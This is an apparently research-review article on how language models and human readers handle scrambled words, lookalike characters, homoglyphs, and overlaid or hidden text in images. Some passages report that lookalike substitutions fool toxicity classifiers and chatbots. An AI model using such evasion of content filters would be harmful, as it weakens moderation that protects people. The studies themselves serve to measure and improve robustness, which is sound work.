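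Some models can read text in which every character is a separate token. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) tested three models on four sets of questions. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B lost 2 to 9 percentage points of accuracy, while Llama-3.2-3B lost 31 to 36. Whole words reappeared in the activations of all three. Accuracy fell when the researchers removed these rebuilt words from the early layers, which shows that the models were using them. However, the share of words rebuilt does not explain why some models cope better than others, since Llama rebuilt 56% to 71% of the words and Qwen only 51% to 55%.

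### How much of a scrambled word a model recovers

These splitting experiments kept the letters in order. Wei and colleagues scrambled them by varying amounts, using 7,556 samples from a collection of Wikipedia passages. They chose words of at least ten letters that are normally single tokens and left the first and last letters in place. Their scramble ratio is the share of a word's inner letters that they shuffled. At a ratio of 0.5, for example, *relationship* became *relatinioshp*, with five of its ten inner letters shuffled. A ten-letter word has eight inner letters, so a ratio of 0.25 amounts to an ordinary swap of two neighbouring letters.

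The researchers also replaced some, all or none of the surrounding words with underscores. At each layer, they calculated the cosine similarity between the activations for the original word's single token and those for the last token of the scrambled word. They tested three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters.

Similarity generally rose from layer to layer. At a ratio of 0.25 it came close to 1 by the final layer, which indicates almost complete recovery. With all the inner letters shuffled, it reached only about 0.5. In the largest model, the scores for heavily scrambled words rose and then fell in the later layers. Wei and colleagues suggest that this model reinterprets such strings as unrelated words. Scores were almost the same with and without the rest of the sentence, even for fully scrambled words.

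A score of 0.5 may mean that the model has recovered very little of the word. In Busigin and Pinter's experiments, the activations for a badly rebuilt word had an average similarity of 0.43 to a different word that shared one of its tokens. They used an older Llama model and measured just before the final layer, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

Wei and colleagues checked their score against the models' behaviour. As scrambling increased, the score fell and the models' predictions of the following text moved further from those for the original word. This supports using the score to rank levels of scrambling, but scrambling could have caused each change separately. Busigin and Pinter provide a more useful check of their own, nearly identical measure. For the fifth of split words with the highest scores, the model's top prediction for the next token was the same as for the intact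 word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the lowest-scoring fifth.

The finding that context adds little to the recovery of scrambled words is also limited to long words and earlier context in one family of models, Llama. Long words have few anagrams, so context is less necessary for identifying them. Llama models process text from left to right, so their representation of a scrambled word cannot include anything from the words after it. A human reader can use those later words to work out what the scrambled word was.

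Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel. Wei and colleagues found heads that consistently directed attention from the last piece of a word to the word's own pieces. In the smallest model, heads 14, 24 and 25 of the final layer did this at every level of scrambling, and more heads did so as scrambling increased. The researchers conclude that models follow a fixed procedure based on word form, while people turn to context when a word is hard to read. But their measure adds up attention over all the pieces of a word, so a word that splits into more pieces can get a higher total for that reason alone. The researchers also did not disable the heads to see whether recovery suffered.

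### Whether people read by word shape

Wei and colleagues base their comparison on the claim that people recognise words "primarily through holistic shape matching". They cite an essay by Kevin Larson, a psychologist at Microsoft, but that essay, *The Science of Word Recognition* (2005), concludes that word shape "is no longer a viable model of word recognition". A 2004 version in the design magazine Eye also explains why psychologists moved from word-shape models to letter-based ones.

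One argument that people recognize words by their shape was that proofreaders miss *tesf* (for *test*) about twice as often as *tesc*. The outline of *tesf* is closer to that of *test*, but *f* also looks more like *t* than *c* does. Larson describes a 1984 experiment that used misspellings of *than* to separate the two explanations. When the new letter resembled the original, readers missed 15% of errors that kept the word's outline (as in *tban*) and 19% of errors that changed it (*tnan*). When the new letter was less similar, they missed 8% of errors that kept the outline (*tdan*) and 10% of errors that changed it (*tman*). Readers therefore missed more errors because the letters looked alike, and keeping the outline had no reliable effect.

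Larson does report some evidence for outlines, from a 1975 study of eye movements. Readers saw a string just ahead of where they were looking, and it changed to *chart* as their eyes moved to it. They looked at *chart* for 240 milliseconds if the string had been *chovt*, which shares some of its letters and has a similar outline, 280 if it had been *chyft*, which shares letters but has a different outline, and 300 if it had been *ebovf*, which shares only the outline. However, seeing CHART in capitals first helped as much as seeing *chart*, even though the outlines differ. This fits the abstract letter identities in Grainger's account of reading.

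The introduction to *See the Text* (Xing, Yan and colleagues, 2025) also mistakenly attributes people's ability to read jumbled words to the words' overall shape. Scrambling often changes a word's outline, as it does in *relatinioshp*, and typed text gives a language model no outline. The "word form" that Wei and colleagues describe consists of the letters and their order, as the tokenizer divides them. Their measurements remain valid, but their contrast between models and people relies on a mistaken account of human reading.

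### How often scrambled words become ambiguous

If a reader ignored the order of inner letters, *form* and *from* would look the same. Sperduti and Moreo counted such cases among the 1.09 million distinct strings in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts. Only 1,372 of them, about 1 in 800, have the same first and last letters and the same inner letters as another word. If the first and last letters can move too, the number rises to 13,904.

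These words are rare in the vocabulary but make up a larger share of running text. The 1,372 words occur an average of 1,828 times each in a corpus of roughly 100 million words, which comes to about 2.5 million occurrences, or about 2.5% of the text. Keeping the outer letters fixed prevents a great deal of ambiguity. If all letters could move, the same calculation would give more than a third of the text, because *who* would match *how* and *with* would match *whit*.

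Context resolves most of the remaining cases. Sperduti and Moreo removed the ambiguous word from 2.55 million sentences and had BERT, a 2018 Google model trained to fill gaps in text, choose among the possible words. It chose correctly 96.6% of the time. It did worse when the possible words appear in similar sentences. For example, it was right only 39% of the time when the missing word was *spectre* and the alternative was *sceptre*. The other words in each sentence were spelled correctly, so the test shows how informative normal context is, not how well BERT reads scrambled text.

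They then trained small versions of BERT on Wikipedia text with the letters of longer words sorted alphabetically. After equal training, the average score on a set of language tests was 0.712 for ordinary text, 0.675 with only the inner letters sorted and 0.694 with all letters sorted. With four times as much training, the inner-letter version reached 0.709, while the all-letter version stayed at 0.694. The model for ordinary text did not get this extra training, so comparing its 0.712 with 0.709 favors the scrambled version. Alphabetical sorting gives each word one fixed new spelling, which the model can learn like any other. The experiment shows that English remains learnable without the order of inner letters, but it does not test whether a model can read a scramble it has never seen.

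### Scrambled words as images

An image preserves the letters that tokens hide, but seeing them was evidently not enough for the 3B version of Qwen2.5-VL to unscramble most words. Xing and colleagues asked the model to restore 3,200 scrambled words. It solved 10.94% when the words were typed and 11.87% when they were images. Further training on instructions in image form raised the image score to 12.50%, or 50 more words than with typed input.

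Xing and colleagues also compared the representations of normal and jumbled sentences. For one sentence, the similarity was 0.60 with typed text and 0.88 with images. Without knowing how similar each system's representations of two unrelated sentences would be, we can't tell how much of this difference reflects better word recognition.

A model that transcribes images can also correct words it should copy exactly. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026), DeepSeek-OCR turned *ayreadl* into *already* and *eepetadr*, a scramble of *repeated*, into *expected*. Both outputs are transcription errors, though the first recovers the intended word.

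### Accuracy on scrambled questions in 2026

Newer models still lose accuracy when words are misspelled. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) swapped neighbouring characters in one word in ten. On school arithmetic problems, the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, fell from 84.5% to 56.9%. Adding fillers such as "um" lengthened the text but lowered accuracy only to 84.0%. The swaps reduced the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 97% to 82% without extended reasoning, and from 96% to 73% with it. Each GPT-5.4 figure comes from only 100 problems, so it is uncertain whether extended reasoning made the loss larger.

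Much of this loss comes from altered numbers rather than from failure to recognise words. A swap can turn 48 into 84, and no reader could tell from the number alone that it had changed. In a sample from four small models, 77% of previously correct answers became wrong when a swap hit a number, compared with 33% when it did not.

Zhu and colleagues also found that models attend heavily to the fragments of misspelled words. Suppressing this attention in one model lowered its arithmetic accuracy by up to 31 points, so the fragments evidently help it recover the intended text.

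*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested two larger models from 2025 on six multiple-choice exams altered with typos, split or merged words, or extra spaces. The most damaging of these changes lowered Claude Opus 4.5's scores by an average of 6.5 percentage points and those of GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, by 9.3. Typos alone lowered Claude's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about 2 points, whereas swapped letters mainly slowed human readers down.

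The results of Zhu and colleagues also give a rough test of whether language models show a transposed-letter effect. Besides swapping letters, they replaced single letters with neighbours on the keyboard. Averaged over the three tasks other than arithmetic, GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning scored 88.7% on normal text, 87.0% with swaps and 77.7% with replacements. Swapped letters disrupted its performance less than wrong letters did, as they do in people. Qwen3.5-9B showed almost no difference, scoring 74.7% with swaps and 74.0% with replacements.

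GPT-5.4's result comes from only 300 questions, and the two kinds of error may have affected different words, since a one-letter word can have its letter replaced but not swapped. A stricter test would give models pairs such as *jugde* and *jupte* that split into the same number of tokens. If large models have learned something like the human tolerance for changes in letter order, they should recover *judge* more often from *jugde* than from *jupte*.

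## Letters replaced by lookalike characters

Replacing letters usually disrupts reading more than swapping their positions, but how much depends on what the replacements look like. Most people can read M4T3R14L as MATERIAL because 4 resembles A, 3 resembles a reversed E and 1 resembles I. Internet users call this spelling style leet. A language model that reads typed text receives 4 as a code that doesn't show its shape, so it has to learn in some other way that 4 can stand for A.

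### Digits and symbols that stand for letters

In *R34D1NG W0RD5 W1TH NUMB3R5* (2008), Perea, Duñabeitia and Carreiras used masked priming to test whether people read such spellings automatically. Their participants were Spanish students who did not know leet. The altered primes had at least three replacements. The students' average response times to real words, in milliseconds, were:

| Prime | Example before MATERIAL | First experiment | Second experiment |
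|---|---|---|---|
| The word itself | MATERIAL | 651 | 558 |
| Lookalike digits | M4T3R14L | 655 | 563 |
| Lookalike symbols | MΔT€R!ΔL | 649 | 556 |
| Other letters | MOTURUOL | 668 | 607 |
| Other digits | M6T2R76L | not tested | 599 |
| Other symbols | M□T%R?□L | not tested | 581 |

Lookalike digits and symbols helped almost as much as the word itself, and the differences of 2 to 5 milliseconds were not statistically reliable. In the second experiment, people responded 36 milliseconds faster after lookalike digits than after other digits. Lookalike symbols worked just as well despite having no numerical value, so the benefit comes from shape. Responses were slowest after wrong letters, probably because wrong letters, unlike squares, support competing words.

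The size of the benefit is uncertain. People responded 13 milliseconds faster after lookalike digits than after wrong letters in the first experiment and 44 milliseconds faster in the second, even though both used the same words. The experiments had only 28 and 24 participants. Primes and targets were both in capitals, so a 4 in the prime partly overlapped the A that then appeared in the same place on the screen. *Visual similarity effects on masked priming* (Kinoshita, Robidoux and colleagues, 2013) removed this overlap by showing the target in lower case. People still responded to *abandon* 21 milliseconds faster after 484NDON than after 676NDON, and only 5 milliseconds slower than after ABANDON.

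### Letters that look like other letters

A letter can also resemble another letter, as Q resembles O. A string with one wrong letter is probably a better prime for a word when the wrong letter looks like the right one. In Marcet and Perea's *Is nevtral NEUTRAL?* (2016), people took 613 milliseconds to respond to NEUTRAL after *nevtral* and 624 after *neztral*. In a second experiment with *i* and *j*, the times were 606 after lookalikes such as *dentjsta* (for the Spanish *dentista*) and 625 after strings such as *dentgsta*. With their usual settings, interactive activation and spatial coding don't predict this difference. They treat PEQPLE and PEYPLE as equally good primes for PEOPLE because each has one wrong letter.

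Kinoshita and colleagues reported in 2013 that lookalike letters make little difference. Their participants responded 8 milliseconds faster after HRHNDON, whose H and R resemble A and B, than after DWDNDON, but the difference was not significant. This result is compatible with Marcet and Perea's, because Kinoshita and colleagues had at most 740 responses per condition, compared with 2,160 for Marcet and Perea, and 8 milliseconds is close to the 11-millisecond advantage for *nevtral*.

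Lookalike digits helped more than lookalike letters, although people confused both kinds with the original letters about equally often in a separate test. A larger sample does not explain the difference. Kinoshita and colleagues suggest that H works poorly as an A because it matches the letter H perfectly, whereas 4 has no better match in a task that involves only letters. Their 2015 experiment with strings such as ABI supports this. Lookalike letters helped in some tasks but not others, but Kinoshita and colleagues found that lookalike digits saved 41 milliseconds in one group and 47 in the other.

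Other evidence seems to show that shape is irrelevant. In 1998, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues compared words such as *kiss*, whose letters look much the same in capitals, with words such as *edge*, whose letters do not. Seeing *edge* sped up responses to EDGE about as much as seeing *kiss* sped up responses to KISS. Arabic letters change shape when they join their neighbours, and these changes did not affect priming either.

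These results are compatible because they involve different kinds of resemblance. The *kiss* and *edge* experiment compared two forms of the same letter, and readers have learned that *e* and E are equally good evidence for that letter. A 4 is not a form of A, so how strongly it suggests A depends on its shape. Readers can therefore recognize words from abstract letter identities even though shape affects how they identify each letter.

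This ambiguity does not last long. Marcet and Perea cite a 2014 experiment in which people judged misspellings they could see clearly. Typical readers accepted *viotin* as a word no more often than *viocin*, but readers with dyslexia accepted *viotin* more often.

A pair of letters can also look like a single character. *Breaking the boundaries* (Fernández-López, Perea and Marcet, 2023) cites an earlier experiment in which *docurnent* primed DOCUMENT about as well as the correct spelling did, because *rn* looks like *m*. The paper's own experiment joined the *i* and *r* of *virtual* into a single new character. Readers responded to the word 10 milliseconds faster after this prime than after *vrtual*, but only 3 milliseconds faster than after *vitual*, a difference that could be due to chance. They apparently recovered the *i* from the joined character, but there was no good evidence that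 they also recovered the *r*.

### Separate codes for identity and order

Readers who are briefly unsure which letter they are seeing might also lose track of which letter came first. If so, swapping P and R, which look alike, should be harder to notice than swapping L and S. Marcet, Ros-García and colleagues tested this prediction in Spanish (*Are letter identity and letter order encoding functionally separable?*, 2026).

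The researchers first confirmed that visual similarity matters when a letter is replaced. People responded to *neutral* in 593 milliseconds after NEUTRAL, 601 after NEVTRAL and 608 after NEZTRAL. New participants then saw primes with two letters either swapped or replaced. When the two letters looked alike, as in DERPESIÓN for *depresión*, responses were 15 milliseconds faster after swaps than after replacements. When the letters looked different, as in EXPUSLIÓN for *expulsión*, the advantage was 10 milliseconds. After allowing for differences between people and words, the researchers estimated that similarity changed the advantage by only 0.92 milliseconds, with a 95% credible interval from −5.91 to 7.76. In a task where people judged whether two strings were the same, the advantage was 20 milliseconds for similar letters and 22 for dissimilar ones.

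Marcet and colleagues conclude that readers work out letter order from identities that no longer depend much on shape. Open bigrams, the overlap model and spatial coding all assume this. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because similarity had an effect of only about 8 milliseconds on replacements, and the interval for swaps in lexical decision nearly includes an effect of that size. In addition, the first experiment used different letter pairs (U and V, I and J), so it did not show that P and R are similar enough to affect priming.

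The result is still awkward for the model that adds up letter shapes, which Agrawal, Hari and Arun proposed in 2020. In that model, swapping two letters changes a neuron's response by

r(PR) − r(RP) = (w₁ − w₂) · [r(P) − r(R)]

The last bracket is smaller when the letters look alike, so the model predicts that such swaps are harder to notice. Researchers could run the same test on an image network trained on pictures of words. If the network has developed abstract letter identities, its tolerance for swaps should not depend on whether the letters look alike. If it relies on shapes, swapping P and R should change its activations less than swapping L and S.

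### Characters as codes and as pixels

Computers store each character as a number, assigned by a standard called Unicode. The capital A is 65, the digit 4 is 52, the Latin *a* is 97 and the Cyrillic *а* is 1072. Characters that have different numbers but look the same, or nearly the same, are called homoglyphs. Unicode has rules for converting some variants of a character into one another. *Data interference* (2025) explains that these rules link characters that share an abstract meaning. The rules keep the Latin and Cyrillic letters separate because they belong to different alphabets.

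A language model's token vectors normally start out random. The cosine similarity between two random vectors with *d* dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of about 1/√*d*, or 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. So at first, A is no closer to 4 than to any other character. Training can bring their vectors together if people write both in the same places, as they do in leet. If nobody uses a lookalike this way, the training text contains little that would link it to the letter.

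A model that reads text as pixels doesn't have to learn all of the similarity between lookalike characters, because some of it is already in the images. When a font draws a Latin and a Cyrillic letter identically, the model receives the same input for both. The images of A and 4 only partly overlap, so the network may start with related activations for them, but training can strengthen or remove that relation.

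In *Hot-Start Chinese Language Modeling* (2026), Xiang and Guan measured this head start by training models to predict the next Chinese character from either character numbers or small pictures. Many Chinese characters share components called radicals. Early in training, characters with the same radical had a cosine similarity of about 0.27 as pictures and at most 0.002 as numbers. After about 8,200 training samples, the model that read pictures predicted 12.3% of characters correctly, compared with 5.8% for the model that read numbers. By the end of training, both reached about 39%. Similar shapes gave the picture model useful information at the start, but both models had to learn from text which characters occur together.

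*One Image, No Tokens* (2026) reports a more lasting advantage in a similar comparison. Picture input improved peak accuracy by up to 21% in relative terms and made the models more robust to corrupted text. Both studies found that pictures speed up early learning, but their results differ on whether the final model is better.

Models that read character codes are most fragile when a lookalike is new to them. *Pixel-KWS* (2026) tested systems that search speech for a typed keyword, replacing letters of the keyword with lookalikes absent from the training text and leaving the audio unchanged. The error rate of a system that reads character codes rose by about 31 percentage points on one test set and 25 on another.

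### Measuring what people can read

In 2019, Steffen Eger and colleagues began directly comparing how people and language software handle text with lookalike characters, in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*. They found that people coped well with substitutions that made the software fail. A fair comparison also requires knowing when an altered word becomes unreadable for people.

In *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023) collected about 30,000 human judgements of the legibility of common English words in which letters had been replaced with characters from more than 100 scripts. Online workers saw two altered versions of a word, but not the word itself, and chose the more legible one or answered that both or neither were legible. In later rounds, the researchers made the two versions closer in difficulty to find the limits of legibility.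 Three people judged each pair in the test set, and at least two of them agreed on 92.7% of pairs.

The researchers then trained models to predict whether people would find a word legible. They scored the predictions with F1, which combines the share of words labeled legible that really are legible with the share of all legible words that the model identifies. The maximum score is 1. TrOCR, a system that reads text in images, scored 0.91. Predictions based only on how many letters had changed and how far the replacements were from the originals scored 0.67, slightly below the 0.68 from labeling every word legible. A simple comparison of pixels scored 0.85, so resemblance to the original letters explains much of what people can read.

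ByT5, a language model that receives text as bytes and never sees an image, scored 0.89. It had evidently learned from text roughly which substitutions people can read and something about which characters look alike, probably because people use lookalikes in similar contexts. But it was less accurate than TrOCR at choosing the more legible of two versions, with 77% correct compared with 86%.

These scores have two limits. The models received the original word along with the altered one, whereas people had to work out the original themselves. People also reported only whether they could read a word, not what they read, so a confident misreading counted as legible. Seth and colleagues left out very short words for this reason, giving the example of *man* altered to *ban*.

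Substitutions that people could read also made a leading toxicity classifier of the time less accurate. GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, recovered fewer of the original words from the new substitutions than from an earlier set, even though people had marked all the new ones as legible.

### How recent models read substitutions

The largest recent test, reported in *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (2025), used Chinese text. Yang, Cui and colleagues altered about 2,500 insulting or hateful sentences in each of eight ways and asked nine language models whether the altered versions were toxic. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini and China's DeepSeek-V3. Newer models have since overtaken all three.

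Two of the eight alterations help compare the effects of shape and familiarity. One replaced characters with lookalikes, and the other replaced the Simplified characters of mainland China with the Traditional ones used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Traditional characters can look very different from Simplified ones (乐 becomes 樂), but they are common in written Chinese. When the instructions were in Chinese, the models detected an average of 86% of the unaltered sentences, 69% of those with lookalikes and 90% of those with Traditional characters. Every model did worse with lookalikes.

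We would expect this if models that read tokens depend on having seen a substitution before. But people also found the lookalikes harder to read. Four native speakers rated the readability of these sentences on a scale from 1 to 5, giving them an average of 3.7, compared with 4.5 for the Traditional ones. Chinese readers have learned the Traditional characters too, so the difference between models and people is less clear than it first appears.

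Detection is also an imperfect measure of reading, because a model can learn to flag unusual text more often without learning to read it. This happened when Yang and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on ten altered examples and tested it on three other kinds of alteration from their set. After training, it flagged at least 95% of the toxic sentences, up from between 51% and 73%, but it also flagged 31% of harmless sentences, up from 3%. Native speakers who checked its explanations found that it often misunderstood the altered words.

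*Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) looked for characters that students can read and chatbots cannot. Most popular models identified many of the lookalikes, but they failed on one version of the digit 7 that people read easily. Because the researchers were searching for failures, the result shows that such gaps exist but not how common they are.

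### What the errors should depend on

These findings lead to a prediction. When a model reads images, its errors should depend on how much the replacement looks like the original letter. When it reads tokens, they should depend on how often people use that replacement in the training data. If S is the visual similarity of a replacement to the original letter and F is how often it stands for that letter in the training data, researchers could fit the same equation to both kinds of input:

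share of words recovered = b₀ + b₁ · S + b₂ · log(F + 1)

b₁ should be larger for image models, and b₂ should be larger for token models. This prediction would be false if token models recovered rare lookalikes as well as common ones, or if image models did better with familiar substitutions than with unfamiliar ones that look just as similar to the original letters.

The main difficulty is that people usually choose replacements that look like the original letters, so similarity and frequency rise together. Leet digits alone are a poor test because a model may read 4 as A from its shape or from having seen the substitution many times. Lookalikes from scripts that people rarely mix with English would have high similarity and low frequency, while Traditional characters that differ greatly from their Simplified forms would have low similarity and high frequency.

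A simpler test would use the symbols from 2008. Δ and € helped Spanish readers as much as digits did, although none of the readers knew leet. A model that reads tokens should recover A from 4 more easily than from Δ if 4 replaces A more often in its training data. Researchers could also give models *nevtral* and *neztral*, as images and as typed text that splits into the same number of tokens. *Nevtral* should be easier to recover in images, but in typed text it should be easier only if people often write *v* for *u*.

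A model that reads text from an image will not make visual errors if it fails to pick out the shapes. In *When MLLMs Miss What Humans Read* (2026), Peng, Huang and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B to read Chinese text that was hard to see in a picture. For the character 搜 ("search"), the model's alternatives tended to sound like 搜. When the researchers added a copy of the picture at one-eighth of its size, the alternatives shifted towards characters that looked like 搜. This example covers only one character, but it suggests that a model falls back on its knowledge of language when it gets too little from the image. A fair test of the prediction should therefore use large, clear print.

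## Cut, overlaid and hidden letters in pictures

Models transcribe large, clear print in images well. They do much worse with letters cut in half, words printed over each other, and words hidden in the light and dark areas of a scene. People can read most of these pictures, though they sometimes have to squint or step back. Research on letters in visual noise explains why squinting helps people and suggests ways to test whether blurring a picture helps models for the same reason.

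### The level of detail people use

Mathematically, any image is a sum of gratings, which are patterns of evenly spaced light and dark stripes. A grating's spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles in a given distance. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies carry sharp edges and fine texture. For letters, a convenient unit is cycles per letter. At 2 cycles per letter, two pairs of light and dark stripes fit across one letter.

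To find out which frequencies people use, researchers add noise (speckle) from one narrow band of frequencies at a time and measure how much people tolerate before recognition fails. Noise does the most harm in the bands people use, which shows what filter recognition depends on. Solomon and Pelli (1994) used this method in *The visual filter mediating letter identification* and found that people identify letters through the same filter they use to detect a plain grating, even though identifying a letter means choosing between many learned categories rather than just telling a pattern from a blank.

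The channel is about one octave wide, so its highest frequency is twice its lowest, according to *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023). *Spatial frequency characteristics of letter identification in central and peripheral vision* (Chung, Legge and Tjan, 2002) reports that earlier studies generally put its centre between 1 and 3 cycles per letter. Every frequency band contains enough information to tell letters apart, yet people rely on a narrow one when they read through noise, as Oruc and Landy point out in *Letter identification*. *Higher-contrast requirements for recognizing low-pass–filtered letters* (Kwon and Legge, 2013) notes that people still name 80% of letters after blurring removes everything finer than 0.9 cycles per letter.

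The channel shifts with the size of the letters. *Letter identification is not scale invariant!* (1997) gives a rule for this, based on several fonts and Chinese characters. Let N be the average number of strokes that a straight line through the letter crosses, and S the letter's apparent size in degrees of visual angle. The centre of the channel, *f*, in cycles per degree, follows

f ∝ (N / S)^(2/3)

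Multiplying both sides by S converts this to cycles per letter:

f · S ∝ N^(2/3) · S^(1/3)

When a reader moves eight times as far away, the letters appear one-eighth as large. The cube root of one-eighth is one-half, so the channel shifts to half as many cycles per letter, and the reader relies on coarser parts of the letter. *Effect of luminance noise on the object frequencies mediating letter identification* cites several studies that also found that people use the edges of large letters and the broader structure of small ones.

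### Why squinting and stepping back help

Distance also makes the finest texture too small for the eye to resolve, while a large hidden letter remains visible. Squinting has a similar effect because half-closed lids and lashes blur the image. In 1973, Scientific American printed the *Mona Lisa* as 560 squares, each a single colour, and noted that people recognise it more easily if they squint or stand at least 10 feet away.

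A simple explanation is that the sharp edges of the squares add high-frequency noise, which blurring removes. Harmon and Julesz tested this in 1973 and found that noise does much more harm when its frequencies lie next to those of the picture. This fits the idea of a narrow channel, which would keep out most noise at more distant frequencies.

Interference between frequencies can't be the whole explanation, however. In *Added noise restores recognizability of coarse quantized images*, Morrone, Burr and Ross (1983) left the edges of the squares at full strength and added more high-frequency noise. People then recognised the portraits more easily, though the extra noise should have made them harder to recognise if interference were the only problem. Morrone and her co-authors suggest that the added noise disrupts the mechanisms that organise the picture into blocks, which lets people see the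 face again. Squinting may therefore help in two ways, by removing interference and by preventing the viewer from grouping the parts wrongly.

The effects of optical blur are also hard to predict from the image alone. In *Critical band masking reveals the effects of optical distortions*, Young and Smithson (2014) found that defocus and two other optical distortions changed the channel for letters, but not in the way the loss of frequencies would predict. A computer-blurred picture therefore only approximates what a squinting person sees.

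### Faint words and crowded letters

Knowing a word helps people identify its letters, as the word superiority effect shows, but it doesn't let them recognise a faint word as a single pattern. Researchers test this by measuring efficiency. They compare a person with an ideal observer, a calculation that makes the best possible use of the information in a noisy image:

efficiency = E(ideal) / E(person)

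E is the contrast energy, roughly the total strength of the word's ink against the background, that the person and the ideal observer each need to reach the same accuracy. An ideal observer can add up weak evidence from all the letters, so each letter of a long word can be fainter. People need every letter to be strong enough to identify separately. The energy they need grows in proportion to the number of letters, while the ideal observer's stays about the same, so people are about half as efficient with a ten-letter word as with a five-letter word. The same limit applies even when people know that the word is one of five very common ones. The result is further evidence against the theory that people read words by their outlines.

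In crowding, a letter that is easy to identify alone can become unrecognisable when other letters are close to it, especially away from the point of fixation. According to Pelli (2008), people detect the features of crowded letters but fail at the second step of recognition, which is combining those features correctly. He cites experiments in which people could no longer judge the tilt of a crowded pattern but still showed the usual after-effect of looking at it.

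Pelli, Palomares and Majaj (2004) distinguish crowding from ordinary masking, in which noise makes the letter disappear. Crowding depends on the gap between letters relative to their distance from the point of fixation, and a common rule is that the gap must be at least about half that distance for letters to be recognized. Stepping back shrinks both distances in the eye's view by the same factor, so it should not relieve crowding. If a hidden word becomes readable from across the room, the loss of fine detail is a more likely cause.

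### Spliced characters and overlaid words

In *Visible Yet Unreadable* (September 2025), Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested models on Chinese characters that were cut up and English letters that were printed over each other. They took 100 four-character Chinese idioms, cut the characters horizontally, vertically or diagonally, and joined half of one to half of another. They also took 100 eight-letter English words, printed the first four letters in red and the last four in green, and laid one half over the other, so that *hardware* became a red *hard* and a green *ware* in the same space.

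Ten native speakers read everything correctly. With the most helpful prompts, Claude Opus 4.1 did best on the idioms, with 5.2% exactly right, and GPT-5 did best on the English words, with about 20%. GPT-5 and Gemini 1.5 Flash reached 5.0% on the idioms. Explaining the task did not reliably help. When told that the picture showed a four-character idiom, Claude Opus 4.1 got none right. The more detailed English prompt also wrongly described the halves as "diagonally fused", and a correct description might have helped more.

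All ten people succeeded, but with a sample this small, the 95% confidence interval still allows for about a quarter of readers to have trouble. The experiment shows that people can solve these pictures, but not that they read them fluently. Zhang and colleagues mention no time limit and report no reading times, so a person could have gradually worked out an idiom from one recognisable half.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that only models find some of the pictures harder than others. Across models and prompts, *keyboard* was read correctly 56% of the time and *hardware* never was, while people reported no real difference between easy and hard items. But people all scored 100%, so their scores cannot show whether *hardware* takes them longer to read.

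They conclude that models lack knowledge of how written symbols fit together and that making models larger may not be enough to fix this. Lack of practice is a simpler explanation for at least part of the failure, since training greatly improved Qwen2.5-VL's reading of half-covered Chinese characters in the experiment by Ding and colleagues. The images of coloured words also contain the necessary information. An image file stores red and green separately, so simple software could largely separate the two halves.

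All of these models are now old. The closest comparable test of fused Chinese characters, in *Position* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), used 40 pictures and 15 models, also from 2025 or earlier. The best two models got 2.5% of the pictures right on the first attempt. With three worked examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 7.5% right on the first attempt and solved 20% at least once in 32 attempts.

### Two texts in the same place

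A September 2026 experiment tested newer models on a different kind of overlay. Eric Lu, founder of the font company Mixfont, designed Decoy Font so that each character combines two letters, one in thin, sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. According to Dezeen's *Decoy Font by Mixfont* (2026), people can read both letters by shifting focus, squinting or changing their distance from the screen.

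İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, made 300 such images and showed them to ten people and six models at 512 × 512 pixels and at 64 × 64. Shrinking removes the thin outlines and leaves the shading. The scores are percentages of texts transcribed exactly, and the models' scores are those with a simple request to transcribe all the text:

| Reader and image size | Outlined text | Shaded text |
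|---|---|---|
| People, 512 pixels | 99.7 | 96.3 |
| Six models, 512 pixels | 80.3 to 98.7 | 0 |
| People, 64 pixels | 0 | 98.7 |
| Six models, 64 pixels | 0 | 93.7 to 100 |

The models included GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. When the prompt explained the two layers and told the models to ignore the outlines, none read more than 1% of the shaded texts in the large images. With this prompt, the two Gemini models usually reported a second text, but it was almost always wrong. Sometimes a model got a few letters of the shaded text right and filled in the rest with plausible ones.

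The comparison is well matched because people and models saw the same images at the same two sizes. It shows that the models can read the shaded letters, but that the outlines somehow prevent them from doing so. One weakness of the human scores is that participants saw both sizes and could sit at any distance, so some may have learned the shaded text from the small version or by leaning back. The experiment also left out the largest models of the time. In Creative Bloq's *This optical illusion font was created to baffle AI* (2026), Lu said that Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra could not read the hidden text either, though some users claimed to have guided models to it.

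### Words hidden in scenes

Image generators can also blend a word into a landscape or a street scene, so that buildings and shadows form the letters. In *SemVink*, Li, Cai and Wang (2025) used an image generator to make HC-Bench, a set of 56 pictures with hidden words and 56 with hidden objects. Eleven models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found between 0% and 5.4% of the words or objects when asked directly. Most models still denied that a word was there when the question named it. After Li and colleagues shrank the pictures to between 32 and 128 pixels, every model scored above 90%.

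Later tests have confirmed the failure at full size but not the size of the improvement:

- *Now You See the Hate* (2026) tested Qwen2-VL-2B, a much smaller model than most of the original eleven. It scored 17.0% on the full-size pictures and only 2.7% after shrinking. When the researchers asked about seven versions of each picture, it scored 98.2%.
- Peng and colleagues tested five models on the 56 hidden words. They read 2% to 5% at full size and between 13% and 34% at one-eighth of the size.

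Differences in models, picture sizes and scoring probably explain some of this disagreement. Li and colleagues allowed a follow-up question that contained the answer, which helps a model that can partly see the word. Using seven versions gives a model more chances to see something, but it may also produce more false sightings. HC-Bench cannot detect these because every picture in it contains something hidden. *ControlTrace* (2026) therefore also tests this method on pictures with nothing hidden in them.

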